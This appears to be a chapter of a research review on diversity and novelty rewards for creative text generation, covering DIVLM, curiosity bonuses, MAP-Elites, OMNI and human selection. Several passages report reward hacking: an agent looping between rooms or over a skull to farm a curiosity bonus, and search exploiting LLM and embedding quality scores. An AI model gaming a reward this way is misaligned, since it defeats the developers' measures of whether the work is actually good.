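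*CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) trains a post-trained model on 12,000 example answers, without a diversity reward. It builds each answer by switching mid-text between the post-trained model and its base model. The post-trained model supplies punctuation and easily predicted words, and the base model supplies words where many continuations are plausible. A pair of special markers surrounds each stretch from the base model. After training, the post-trained model inserts these markers itself when it writes.

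In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the average distance between stories from 0.309 to 0.458. A version without the markers reached 0.444, so most of the increase came from the mixed text. The markers seem to have improved quality more in some other models. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, relevance to the prompt was 2.76 out of 5 without them and 3.84 with them.

All five models tested still scored lower on relevance and coherence than their original versions. The Llama model's relevance score fell from 3.99 to 3.39. Yet a separate reward model for writing quality scored the new stories higher in four of the five cases, so the automatic evaluations conflict on whether the writing got better or worse.

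Sahu and colleagues also showed three students sets of five short stories from the original Llama model and the retrained one. The students found the retrained model's set more creative in 70.3% of comparisons and more diverse in 57.4%, though the diversity result could be due to chance. They agreed so little about quality that the researchers set those judgements aside. The creativity result is good evidence that the students noticed something they liked, but it doesn't settle whether the stories were better.

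DIVLM combines a wider starting range with a gated reward. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) first continued pre-training a base model on about 18 million tokens of novels and other long fiction. The resulting model couldn't follow instructions well, so they added to it 60% of the difference in weights between the ordinary post-trained model and its base.

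The next training stage used GRPO with groups of ten stories. The quality score checks whether a story follows the prompt, is complete and has no commentary about itself. A story that passes at least two of the three checks also earns a reward for diversity in genre, style, tone and names. For tone, an LLM judge labels each story humorous, sombre or neutral, and the ideal group has three or four of each. If eight of the ten are humorous, each of those eight gets only a third of the full score for tone. For names, a story scores highest if none of its character or place names appear in the other nine. A cap stops the policy from raising its score by adding extra names.

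| Llama-3.1-8B | Complete stories | Average diversity reward | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.6% | 0.378 | 0.125 |
| After continued pre-training | 11.1% | 0.570 | 0.174 |
| After both phases | 98.5% | 0.705 | 0.226 |
| Reward training only | 98.6% | 0.447 | 0.167 |

Continued pre-training made the stories more varied but left most of them unfinished, which reward training then fixed. Reward training alone produced complete stories with much less variety, so starting from a more varied model clearly helped. Human stories for the same prompts had an average distance of 0.297, and DIVLM closed a little over half of the gap between the original model and the human stories.

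Three people rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5. DIVLM scored 4.02 for quality and 3.87 for diversity. One rival method had almost the same quality but scored 2.82 for diversity. Another, which changes preference training to favour unusual answers, scored 2.95 for diversity and 1.79 for quality, the lowest quality rating of any method. Its embedding distance was slightly higher than DIVLM's, so an automatic comparison of diversity could have ranked it above DIVLM. The raters didn't see stories from the original model, so their scores can't be used to measure how much DIVLM improved on it.

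When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos added 40% or less of the post-trained model's weight difference, the starting model was too rough for the gate to work well. The policy either never reached the quality threshold or couldn't stay above it, so it never trained on diversity for long. First attempts at a story told from inside the lock have a similar problem. A gate protects good unusual stories from competition with good ordinary ones, but it gives no credit to an unusual story that isn't good yet.

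These methods also do little to reward novelty. Under DIVLM, a group in which exactly one story has a character called Elias can earn the full reward for names, even if every other group contains an Elias too. DivPO, DARLING, DPWriter, MoDA and DiverseGRPO likewise compare an answer only with others for the same prompt, so a policy could earn a high diversity reward under any of these methods by producing the same varied set of clichés every time.

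## The view that novelty and learning should be rewarded

Some researchers would make the reward depend on earlier outputs, so that a policy can't keep getting the same reward for the same clichés. The first story told from inside the lock would receive a high reward, and the hundredth almost none, even if it were just as good. Novelty search already works this way, because its archive grows as the search proceeds. Other methods measure newness by how badly a program predicts something, or by how much the program learns from it.

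### Surprise and learning

In 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a system with two parts, a predictor that guesses the next observation and another part that chooses actions. The system's reward is the predictor's error. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) calls this a curiosity reward. Familiar places become predictable and stop producing reward, so the system can get more reward by going elsewhere.

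An agent rewarded for encountering things it can't predict might watch a television showing static forever, because no amount of experience helps it predict the next frame. Researchers call this the noisy television problem. A system that writes stories could similarly earn reward by producing random strings of words.

Schmidhuber's answer, from 1991, was to reward improvement in prediction instead of error. He later put this in terms of compression, since anything predictable takes fewer bits to store. If an observer needs $C_t(D)$ bits to store some data $D$ at time $t$, the reward for further study is

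$$C_{t-1}(D) - C_t(D).$$

Jürgen Schmidhuber describes data as beautiful to an observer who can store them in few bits, and as interesting only while the observer is still learning to store them in fewer.

Suppose an observer studies three strings of 100 binary digits for four days. The first repeats a pattern that the observer already knows, the second is pure noise, and the third follows a rule that the observer can work out. (The numbers are again inventions.)

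| String | Bits needed on days 1 to 4 | Total reward for surprise | Total reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known pattern | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Noise | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 400 | 0 |
| Learnable pattern | 100, 60, 20, 20 | 200 | 80 |

If the reward for surprise is the number of bits needed each day, noise gets the highest reward. Memorising the noise wouldn't help, because the memory would take up 100 bits. A reward for progress is given only for the learnable pattern, and it stops on the fourth day, when the observer has to look for something else.

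Schmidhuber thinks this explains a good deal about art. A listener gains little from a song she has just heard ten times, or from one whose structure she can't follow. He suggests this is why Schoenberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop, and why people who have studied it like it more. He admits that his evidence is mostly anecdotal, and proposes experiments to test whether people's enjoyment peaks when their predictions improve fastest.

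The theory also makes interest depend on the particular observer. A language model that has read a million family tales has little left to learn from another, so a reward for learning would usefully discourage more of them. But the same model might learn a lot from an unfamiliar bus timetable, which few readers would consider a good story.

### Curiosity in a video game

Measuring progress takes a lot of computation because the program has to keep checking how much its predictions have improved. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) therefore went back to prediction error but changed what the program has to predict. Their main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps to collect keys and treasure. Salimans and Chen (2018) report in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that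 random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps.

The method uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$. The second, $\hat f$, trains on the screens that the agent has visited and tries to produce the same numbers. The agent's bonus is the remaining error,

$$\|\hat f(x)-f(x)\|^2.$$

The numbers themselves mean nothing. But the second network can match them only on screens similar to those it has trained on, so a large error indicates a new kind of screen. And because $f$ always gives the same answer for the same screen, the outcome of a coin toss doesn't stay surprising. (Static would still supply endless new screens, so this probably reduces the noisy television problem without removing it.)

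With the bonus, the agent scored 8,152 on average, compared with 2,497 without it and 4,753 for human players. Burda and colleagues also tried a bonus for failing to predict the next screen, but that agent scored only 400 and ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the player's last action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not reliably predict which room it would be in next. Moving between the rooms therefore kept earning the bonus, just as watching a noisy television would.

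An agent that received only the bonus, with no information about the score, found 21 of the first level's 24 rooms in one run. This is good evidence that curiosity alone can drive exploration, but curiosity has limits. To finish the level, a player must save two keys for the last two doors and give up the immediate reward for opening nearer ones. The agent rarely did this. Once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that this kept earning a bonus because such dangerous moments stayed rare in the agent's experience.

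Later work kept the basic idea. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) also trains the first network, and *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) still used the original bonus for this game. But the bonus's success may not carry over to writing, where nonsense can be endlessly novel, as empty space was in the maze without an outer wall.

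### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity search avoids this problem by collecting works that are both good and different. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced a widely used version called MAP-Elites. The user chooses a measure of quality and a few dimensions along which works should vary, then divides each dimension into steps. The result is a grid of cells. The program picks a stored work at random, makes an altered copy, and finds the cell where the copy belongs. It keeps the copy if the cell is empty or if the copy is better than the work already there. (Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which search for programs that a computer can check, also build on stored earlier attempts.)

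With five genres of poem and five tones, the grid has 25 cells. Suppose it starts with one reflective sonnet, rated 7 out of 10.

| Parent | New poem | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective sonnet (7) | Dark ballad | 5 | Kept, because the cell is empty |
| Dark ballad (5) | Dark haiku | 8 | Kept, because the cell is empty |
| Dark haiku (8) | Reflective sonnet | 6 | Discarded, because the cell holds a 7 |
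| Reflective sonnet (7) | Dark ballad | 6 | Replaces the ballad rated 5 |

The first ballad would have lost to the sonnet in a direct comparison, yet it led to the best poem in the collection. Mouret and Clune call this movement between cells goal switching. They cite an experiment in which searching all the cells at once produced better results in each cell than searching each one separately. The standard for each cell also rises during the search, since a dark ballad rated 5 is kept only until a better one is found.

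*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to rate and sort poems. In each round, GPT-4 rewrote a stored poem in a different genre and tone, labelled the result and rated it from 1 to 10. After 200 rounds, the ratings of the best poems for each combination of genre and tone added up to 130 out of a possible 250. The total was 76 when GPT-4 simply wrote 200 poems, and 99 when it kept rewriting the same starting poem.

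This comparison favours MAP-Elites, because an empty cell adds nothing to the total and the other two methods were not designed to fill cells. Even MAP-Elites left some cells empty, including ones for limericks. Bradley and colleagues then told GPT-4 which genre and tone to aim for in each rewrite. These targeted rewrites did only about as well as asking for a new poem of a given genre and tone, with no search. So if one can name the kinds of poem one wants, it may be enough to ask for them, at least with a capable model.

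The study with human raters used a smaller model, which wrote opinions about vegetables and stories about a spy and a politician. Six people, drawn from the co-authors and their colleagues, gave 280 ratings, two for each text, without knowing which method had produced it. On a combined score for quality and variety, MAP-Elites got 0.772. Repeatedly using one prompt with three handwritten examples got 0.767, and its texts had a higher average quality (4.13 out of 5, against 3.90 for MAP-Elites). A search for quality alone got 0.650. The ratings support searching for variety over searching only for quality, but they don't show that searching beats a good fixed prompt.

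The ratings also revealed some reward hacking. The language model's quality scores generally rose with people's, but the relationship disappeared among the texts with the very highest scores. An alternative that used embeddings did worse. It scored an opinion piece by its closeness to the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", and the search produced texts that closely resembled the phrase.

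Any search of this kind also depends on the dimensions someone chose. Mouret and Clune note that the stored works are diverse "at least according to the dimensions of the feature space". A grid of genres and tones has no cell for stories told from inside the lock. A clumsy first attempt at one might be placed with the reflective comedies and discarded in favor of a more polished story about a grandmother. When Bradley and colleagues sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interact.

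Adding dimensions helps only up to a point, because six dimensions with five steps each already give 15,625 cells. Most would stay empty for a long time, and a poem that enters an empty cell doesn't have to be good. Bradley and colleagues suggest asking a language model which dimensions a person would care about. Other researchers learn the dimensions from human judgements of similarity.

### Evolving prompts

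Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, avoid naming dimensions by searching for instructions instead of finished works. They evolve a set of ten system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the user's request. For each answer, the program picks one of the ten at random, without changing the model itself.

The program builds the set one prompt at a time. A language model proposes new candidates by revising earlier ones, and a judge estimates the quality $Q$ of the answers that each candidate produces. If $D$ measures how much the answers under two prompts differ, the next prompt is

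$$I_{k+1} = \arg\max_{I:\;Q(I)\ge\tau}\;\;\min_{J\in\{I_0,\dots,I_k\}} D(I,J)$$

where $I_0$ is the model's default prompt and $\tau$ is the quality threshold. In other words, the program adds the acceptable prompt whose nearest rival is furthest away. As the set grows, a candidate that would have been a good choice early on may become redundant. The default prompt counts as a rival but never joins the set, which pushes the search away from the model's usual answers.

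Chen and colleagues tested three small models on four sets of tasks, and another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores.

| Method | Quality | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 3.72 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Ten prompts, not evolved | 3.50 | 2.95 | 3.05 |
| Ten evolved prompts | 3.30 | 3.43 | 3.34 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 2.35 | 2.38 | 3.67 |

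The evolved prompts had the highest combined score in 8 of the 12 model-task pairs. However, most of the gain over the default came simply from using ten different prompts. Evolving them raised diversity by about half a point and novelty by 0.3, but lowered quality by 0.2. Verbalized Sampling, which asks for several answers with their probabilities, seems to work poorly with these small models.

Novelty here means distance from the same model's ordinary answers, so the default prompt gets the lowest possible score. A cliché that the model seldom writes would still count as novel. The ten prompts stay fixed once the search ends, and if thousands of people used them, the answers they produce might become familiar too. Chen and colleagues leave studies with human readers to future work.

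The prompts seem to transfer to larger models. Those evolved on a 1.7-billion-parameter model raised the diversity of a 32-billion-parameter model by 1.28 points and its novelty by 2.09, while quality fell by only 0.11.

### Asking a model what is interesting

Other researchers, including Lehman and Stanley, doubt that any formula for novelty or learning will be enough. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) describe a robot that keeps rearranging silverware. Each arrangement is new and learnable, so the robot could earn rewards for novelty and learning progress indefinitely without doing anything worthwhile. They argue that handwritten measures of what is interesting have repeatedly failed in this way, because a system can satisfy them with trivial variety. Their argument generalises from past failures and is not a proof, but it is consistent with the behaviour of the agent that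 kept jumping over the skull.

The OMNI method combines learning progress with a language model's judgement. It tracks an agent's success at each task and has the agent practise more on tasks where its success rate is changing. The language model is then given a list of what the agent can already do and labels other tasks as interesting or boring. OMNI cuts the chance of practising a boring task to a thousandth.

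The test of OMNI used Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. It included 15 interesting tasks, such as collecting wood, 90 boring ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. The table gives the median number of tasks on which the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

| How the program chose tasks | All tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
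|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| Learning progress and a language model | 82 | 14 |

Practising the interesting tasks even helped the agent learn more of the boring ones. GPT-3, the language model, did almost as well as a perfect list of interesting tasks would have. But the test was fairly easy, since the boring tasks were mostly obvious repetitions. In other versions of the test, the boring tasks were combinations or rewordings of the interesting ones. The experiment shows that a language model can recognise trivial variety, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the model can recognise a valuable idea unlike any it has seen.

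Following learning progress might also help a policy improve on clumsy first attempts. Suppose the scores for a policy's stories from inside the lock rise from 3 to 4 to 5, while its family tales stay at 8. A reward for quality would favour the family tales, but a program that follows learning progress would have the policy practise the weaker kind. The program would need a score that reliably detects small improvements in bad stories. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues tested OMNI only on agents in simulated worlds.

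In OMNI's successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), the language model also invents the tasks. It writes each one as code for a simulated robot, including the surroundings, the reward and a test of success. The model first receives similar tasks from an archive, including ones that the robot failed. A check then compares the proposed task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. After the robot learned to cross one bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, it got a bridge with both. When it failed to push a box on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing.

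In runs that assumed the robot would succeed at everything, the tasks were significantly more varied with both the archive and the judgements of interest than when either was removed. A second comparison actually trained the robot and counted the tasks it learned that a language model rated as interesting. The full system again scored higher, but this measure is partly circular, because the system had already used a language model to choose interesting tasks. The program that judged whether the robot had completed a task was also imperfect, and its verdicts matched people's 72.7% of the time in a study with 50 participants.

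### Leaving the choice to models

Earle and colleagues gave models much more freedom by having them replace Picbreeder's users. The models, mostly Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose which pictures to breed and publish over 2,000 sessions, with no set goal. They often published dozens of near-copies, and reused the same few pictures as parents more than people had. In one version, the program gave each session one of up to 1,000 personalities. The personality "searching for the dry red color of terracotta clay" led to a large set of almost identical reddish squares.

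Earle and colleagues measured the variety of things the pictures showed by having a model caption them and calculating how widely the captions' embeddings were spread. People's pictures scored 0.730. The models' pictures scored 0.696 without personalities, barely above random choices at 0.692, but 0.734 with 1,000 personalities, about the same as people's. However, 10% to 20% of the pictures in that last collection were busy patterns that nobody could interpret, and Earle and colleagues suspect that these fooled the models. The models weren't rewarded for scoring high on this measure, and a search that rewarded high scores would probably produce such patterns faster.

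Supporters of these methods have three answers to the objection that novelty is easy to produce, even with noise. Noise offers no lasting learning progress, a quality threshold should exclude it, and a language model should rate it as uninteresting. The first answer is sound in theory. The other two depend on the judge's ability to reject noise, and in this experiment the models themselves chose the uninterpretable pictures.

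A model also learns what counts as interesting from what people have already written, so it may favour familiar ideas. Faldor and colleagues reply that even familiar tasks can be useful for training, and that they searched online for their system's tasks and found no matches. They think a model that sees a growing archive of discoveries might learn to judge things far from its training data, but they haven't tested this. The search is some evidence that the tasks were new, but it doesn't show that the model would recognise a new kind of value.

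Zhang, Lehman and colleagues expect language models to get better at judging what is interesting as the models improve. That may be true in general, but Earle and colleagues found that the newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro because it focused more narrowly on perfecting particular images. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues also expect any model of what is interesting to develop faults once a system trains against it. They propose having people rate what the model rates as interesting, and retraining it on those ratings as often as necessary.

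## The view that people must go on selecting

If people check a model's judgments of what is interesting only from time to time, the model still makes most of the choices. People could instead keep choosing, which Secretan and colleagues, who built Picbreeder, consider the natural approach where success is subjective and hard to formalise. Suppose an editor asks for a warm story about a lost key, reads twenty drafts and stops at a clumsy one told from inside the lock. She couldn't have asked for it because she hadn't thought of it, and now she no longer wants a warm story. A reward model trained on her earlier choices would probably have ranked the draft near the bottom.

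Tastes also differ between people. Another editor might have stopped at a comedy, and a system that had to please both might have settled on something neither liked much. Secretan and colleagues report that this tends to happen when a program pools its users' votes. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make a similar criticism of reward models, which usually represent an average of many people's preferences.

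People may also recognise what they like without being able to describe it. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025), a review, reports that sound quality and a good match with the request explain only part of what listeners prefer. The rest may still be measurable, but not with those two scores.

These arguments are strong against a score fixed in advance but weaker against one that developers keep updating from people's choices. The case for human involvement therefore depends heavily on what people do. They can select the works that a search builds on, rate works so that a program can learn from the ratings, or write with a model's help. The case is strongest for selecting and weakest for writing with a model.

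### Interactive evolution and tired users

Picbreeder uses interactive evolution, in which a person's choices replace the score. Other researchers have used the method to create jazz melodies, three-dimensional models and police sketches of suspects.

The main limit is fatigue. Secretan and colleagues cite a review by Takagi, which found that one person normally keeps selecting for 10 to 20 generations. At Picbreeder's 15 pictures per generation, 20 generations means looking at 300 pictures, which is tolerable. Reading 300 short stories at two minutes each would take ten hours.

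Picbreeder reduces the work by letting people branch, or continue from a picture that someone else has published. Breeding one landscape from scratch took 40 generations, but breeding a new landscape from an existing one took 14. More than 98% of the site's top-rated pictures took more than 20 generations in total, so one person could have bred very few of them in a normal session. Branching also avoids the problem with pooled votes, because everyone works on their own copy and the original stays available.

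However, it doesn't supply people who want to do the choosing. In its first three years, Picbreeder had over 85,000 visits but only about 500 registered users. The ten users who published most made more than half of the top-rated pictures, and one user published over 2,500 pictures, about a third of the total. A good deal of the site's success therefore came from a few enthusiasts, and a company that wants to train a model on millions of stories can't count on finding such people.

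### Replacing the users with a model

Earle and colleagues tested most directly whether the selector has to be a person, by replacing Picbreeder's users with a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. In each session, the model first saw 100 pictures from a shared archive. A fifth were top-rated, a fifth were the best-rated recent pictures, and the rest were a mix of the pictures most often branched from, the latest pictures and a random selection. The model could branch from one of them or start afresh. It then chose parents from 15 pictures at a time, and in the 20th generation it had to publish one picture and give it a title.

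Ten sessions ran at once and added pictures to the same archive. After every five new pictures, a fresh copy of the model, with no memory of what had happened, rated a sample of the archive from 1 to 5. Earle and colleagues ran each version of the experiment six times.

Earle and colleagues gave the models no target picture but told them to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects. That instruction, which Picbreeder's visitors did not have, may have steered the models towards conventional subjects. The models' sessions also had a fixed length, while half of the human sessions lasted 11 generations or fewer and the longest lasted 765. Earle and colleagues think the freedom to stop or continue is probably important, but when they gave it to the models, the models quickly published one near-copy after another.

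Earle and colleagues turned every picture in the archive into an embedding and picked 100 that were far apart. Visual coverage is the smallest radius at which equal spheres around these 100 contain every picture, so an archive of near-copies scores low. Semantic recall reflects how closely the archive's best match resembles each of 1,824 things one could draw, such as animals and tools. The table gives the averages, and higher is better for both.

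| Who chose | Visual coverage | Semantic recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.080 |
| Model, default version | 0.614 | 0.087 |
| Model, with a quarter of breeding choices random | 0.638 | 0.088 |
| Model, no memory | 0.527 | 0.082 |
| Model, memory of ten steps | 0.512 | 0.079 |
| Model, memory of the whole session | 0.595 | 0.083 |
| Model, 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.088 |
| People | 0.681 | 0.089 |

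By default, the model's archive was visually no more varied than one made by random choice, although its pictures looked more like real things. When the program replaced a quarter of the model's breeding choices with random ones, variety rose and the pictures stayed recognisable. Replacing three quarters added almost no further variety (0.639) and made the pictures harder to recognise. Even with many random choices, the models reused the same few published pictures as parents almost as often.

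More memory did not consistently make the archive more varied. The default model could see one earlier step of its session, and without that step it often published duplicates. With ten steps, the archive was about as uniform as with none. Models that could see the whole session did better than those with ten steps, perhaps only because Earle and colleagues also asked them to explain how each new picture differed from those already in the archive.

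*The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, the project's website, lists the top-rated images from one of the ten-step runs. All of them were drink-can lids seen from above, with titles such as "Pop Top" and perfect ratings of 5.00. The copies of the model that rated the pictures had no memory of the run, but they had the same preferences as the copies that chose them, so their ratings were not an independent check. Because each session began with a sample that favoured highly rated pictures, the ratings may well have led to more lids.

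People can become fixated too. One of Picbreeder's most active users kept breeding simple shapes and straight lines. But the other users had different obsessions, such as insects or faces, so one person's fixation didn't take over the site.

The results with personalities support this explanation. Giving the model 1,000 different personalities closed about three quarters of the gap in visual coverage between the default version and people. With only ten, coverage was slightly lower than with none, because each personality kept to its own part of the archive. Earle and colleagues suggest that with 1,000, the sample seldom included a model's own earlier work, so the model had to build on pictures it wouldn't have made. They haven't tested this, but if it is right, people contributed partly by disagreeing with one another, and developers can imitate some of that disagreement.

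With 100 personalities, the models matched people's semantic recall, and with 1,000 they slightly exceeded people's score for the variety of things shown. But Earle and colleagues find the human archive more diverse and evocative, with bolder leaps from one picture to the next and sharper results. This is only their own impression, and they presumably knew which archive was which. They suggest a study with human judges but haven't run one. Still, the uninterpretable patterns in the archive with 1,000 personalities are a good reason not to rely on the scores alone.

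The networks bred by models were also less well organised than those bred by people. When Earle and colleagues altered single connections in a skull bred by a model, the picture mostly still looked like a skull, which was not true of the skull produced by gradient descent. But no connection had an effect as clear as opening the mouth or closing an eye. This fits the idea that searching without a target picture helps and that people add something more, although the evidence is a single skull that was less refined than the original.

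Replacing volunteers with the model is also expensive. An archive of about 10,000 pictures costs around $10,000 to produce when the model is given the full history of each session. The price will presumably fall, but that alone won't improve the models' taste.

### Sharing the search with an optimiser

A program can also propose what to try next and leave the testing to a person. Chan, Dudley and colleagues studied this arrangement with 40 novice designers in *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Designing Interaction Techniques* (2022). The task was to adjust how a virtual hand follows a real one, and what feedback the user feels, so that people in virtual reality could touch objects quickly and accurately.

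Half the designers chose the settings themselves. The other half tried settings proposed by a Bayesian optimiser, a program that uses the results so far to predict how well untested designs will work. It proposes both designs that look promising and designs whose predicted results are uncertain.

The designers with the optimiser explored more of the possible settings, produced more accurate designs and reported less mental effort. But they felt less creative and less in charge, and had less sense that the design was their own. Chan and colleagues conclude that an optimiser can support novices where control isn't critical.

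This counts against the view that people must choose, because the people who chose for themselves explored less. Unlike the optimiser, designers often become attached to an early idea. However, the quality of a story is harder to measure than speed or accuracy. The designers were also novices, whom Chan and colleagues expected to benefit most, and an experienced designer might know better where to look.

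The loss of control matters partly because people who don't feel that a work is theirs may stop exploring. But this loss doesn't seem inevitable. *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (2025) describes earlier research as mixed. Some studies found that people felt less in control when they built on a model's ideas, while another found that they kept a strong sense of control when the system guided them to refine its output step by step. Woolley's experiment with robots in a maze also suggests a better division of labour, with novelty search supplying the candidates and a person choosing among them.

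### Learning from ratings and edits

Ratings take less of people's time because a program can learn from a limited number of them and then judge new works on its own. Ding and colleagues ask people which works are alike, rather than which they prefer, and use the answers to choose the dimensions of a MAP-Elites grid.

A rater sees three pictures and says whether the second or the third is more similar to the first. The program represents each picture by a few numbers, $z$, which give its position on the grid. If the rater picks the second picture, the program adjusts how it calculates these positions to reduce

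$$\max\big(0,\; m + D(z_1,z_2) - D(z_1,z_3)\big)$$

where $D$ is the distance between two positions and $m$ is a margin. Suppose the margin is 1, and the first picture is at a distance of 3 from the second and 2 from the third. The loss is 2, so training moves the first two closer together and the third away. Once the distances are 1 and 3, the loss is zero and this answer has no further effect.

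The method, QDHF, repeats this during the search because the first pictures are often poor, and the differences between them may not be the ones that matter among good pictures later. Ding and colleagues tested these updates on a robot in a maze, using the robot's true positions to simulate a rater's answers. The search reached 51.3% of the cells in a grid of the maze with updates and 37.9% without them. It reached 52.7% when it used the true positions as dimensions.

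But the search didn't keep everything it found, and the robots in QDHF's final archive covered only 27.2% of the cells, against 52.6% when the program used the true positions. The learned dimensions were evidently good enough to guide the search, but they also led the program to discard many robots whose true positions differed from those of the robots it kept.

Ding and colleagues also used QDHF with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In a blind study with 50 people, 58.4% of the answers favoured QDHF's sets of images and 31.9% favoured sets selected only for matching the prompt. People also judged QDHF's sets more diverse in 66.7% of answers, and the other sets more diverse in 24.8%. Nobody gave feedback during the search. DreamSim, a model trained on people's similarity judgements, measured how similar the images were, and another model scored how well each image matched its prompt.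 The result supports learning from people, but it also suggests that they needn't take part in the search once a model has learned enough from them.

People can also teach a program by editing its work. A rater choosing between two bad paragraphs gives little information about what a good one looks like. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, therefore used 1,282 paragraphs by language models, each paired with a version that an expert had improved. They trained reward models to prefer the edited version and to predict scores from 1 to 10 for the paragraphs before and after editing. Each pair appeared in both orders during training, so a model couldn't do well by always picking the same position.

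The best of these reward models matched 74% of 4,729 test judgements, most of them made by experts. Leading language models without this training mostly did little better than chance. One of them rated its own account of a restaurant meal above the original by Annie Ernaux, a winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature. Chakrabarty and colleagues then had a model write several revisions of a draft and used the reward model to pick the best. Nine experienced writers agreed with the reward model's rankings 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when its scores for the two texts differed by more than a point.

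This is real progress in quality, especially from so few examples. But every edit started from a model's draft, so the reward model may have learned more about polishing typical stories than about recognising unusual ones. If it consistently rewards the same corrections, stories could become better but more alike.

The evidence from music on what human ratings add is more mixed. *MusicRL* (2024) describes training MusicLM, which makes music from written descriptions, with a reward model trained on users' choices between pairs of clips. Listeners preferred the resulting music to the original model's 74% of the time. They preferred it 83% of the time when the reward came from automatic measures of sound quality and fit with the description. These figures come from separate comparisons with the original model, so they don't show which reward was better. A version trained with both kinds of reward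 beat every alternative more than 62% of the time, so the users' choices evidently added something that the automatic measures had missed.

Once developers have turned ratings into a reward model, however, the raters no longer choose anything, and any bias they had towards familiar text probably stays in the scores. QDHF avoids part of this problem because its raters judge how similar works are, not which is better. Even if they all disliked stories told from inside the lock, they could still agree that such a story is unlike the others, which would give it its own place on the grid.

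### Writing with a model's help

Writing every sentence of a story might seem to give a person more control than only selecting or rating. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

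Stories were rated 5.4% higher for novelty when writers had access to one idea and 8.1% higher when they had access to five. Writers who had done poorly on a test that asked them to find unrelated words gained the most, and those who had done well gained almost nothing. But the stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five. These increases are about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among stories by people working alone.

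Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by using the model, but readers as a group get a narrower range of stories. The writers rated their own stories no higher with help than without it, so they don't seem to have noticed the improvement. They would have been even less likely to notice the loss of variety, since they didn't see one another's work.

The narrowing may have occurred because everyone who wanted help got it from the same model with much the same prompt. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, repeated the experiment with 300 plots that GPT-4o had written as ten different characters. Writing as Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean, it produced a plot about a hotel that drifts off into space. The average similarity of the stories did not differ significantly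 between the groups: it was 90.6 for people working alone, 90.1 for those offered one plot and 90.2 for those offered five.

With only 97 stories, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, but its margins of error mostly rule out a rise as large as the one Doshi and Hauser found. A better test would have included a group that received plots from the original prompt, to compare both kinds of help in the same experiment. For now, the evidence suggests that varied ideas can prevent much of the narrowing.

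Most people probably don't go on selecting. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) pooled 61 results from 19 studies comparing people who used generative AI with people who worked without it. Works made with AI were somewhat more alike. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations, which is small. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random work made with AI would score higher than a random work made without it about 59% of the time.

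The effect was strongest when people had to generate ideas for a specific problem, such as improving public transport (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). It was weaker in very open exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Most of the studies involved text, so the average may not hold for music or other arts.

The studies compare the works people made, not how well they chose among a search's candidates, so they don't show that people are poor selectors. But de Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that the narrowing can persist after people stop using AI, and that it appears in essays and artworks outside the laboratory. Both findings rest on only a few studies. If they hold up, they would weaken the case for human selectors too, since people whose ideas had converged would be less able to correct a model's narrow selections.

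## How creative quality is turned into a score

Even developers who would rather let people select stories need an automatic score to train a model on millions of them. The diversity rewards described earlier also need a quality score to keep out nonsense. Developers can base this score on readers' choices, written criteria, a mix of taste and checkable instructions, or the model's own probabilities. Each of these can narrow the model's stories in a different way.

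### Learning from readers' choices

To train a reward model on pairs of stories, developers usually assume that a reader's choice between A and B depends only on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

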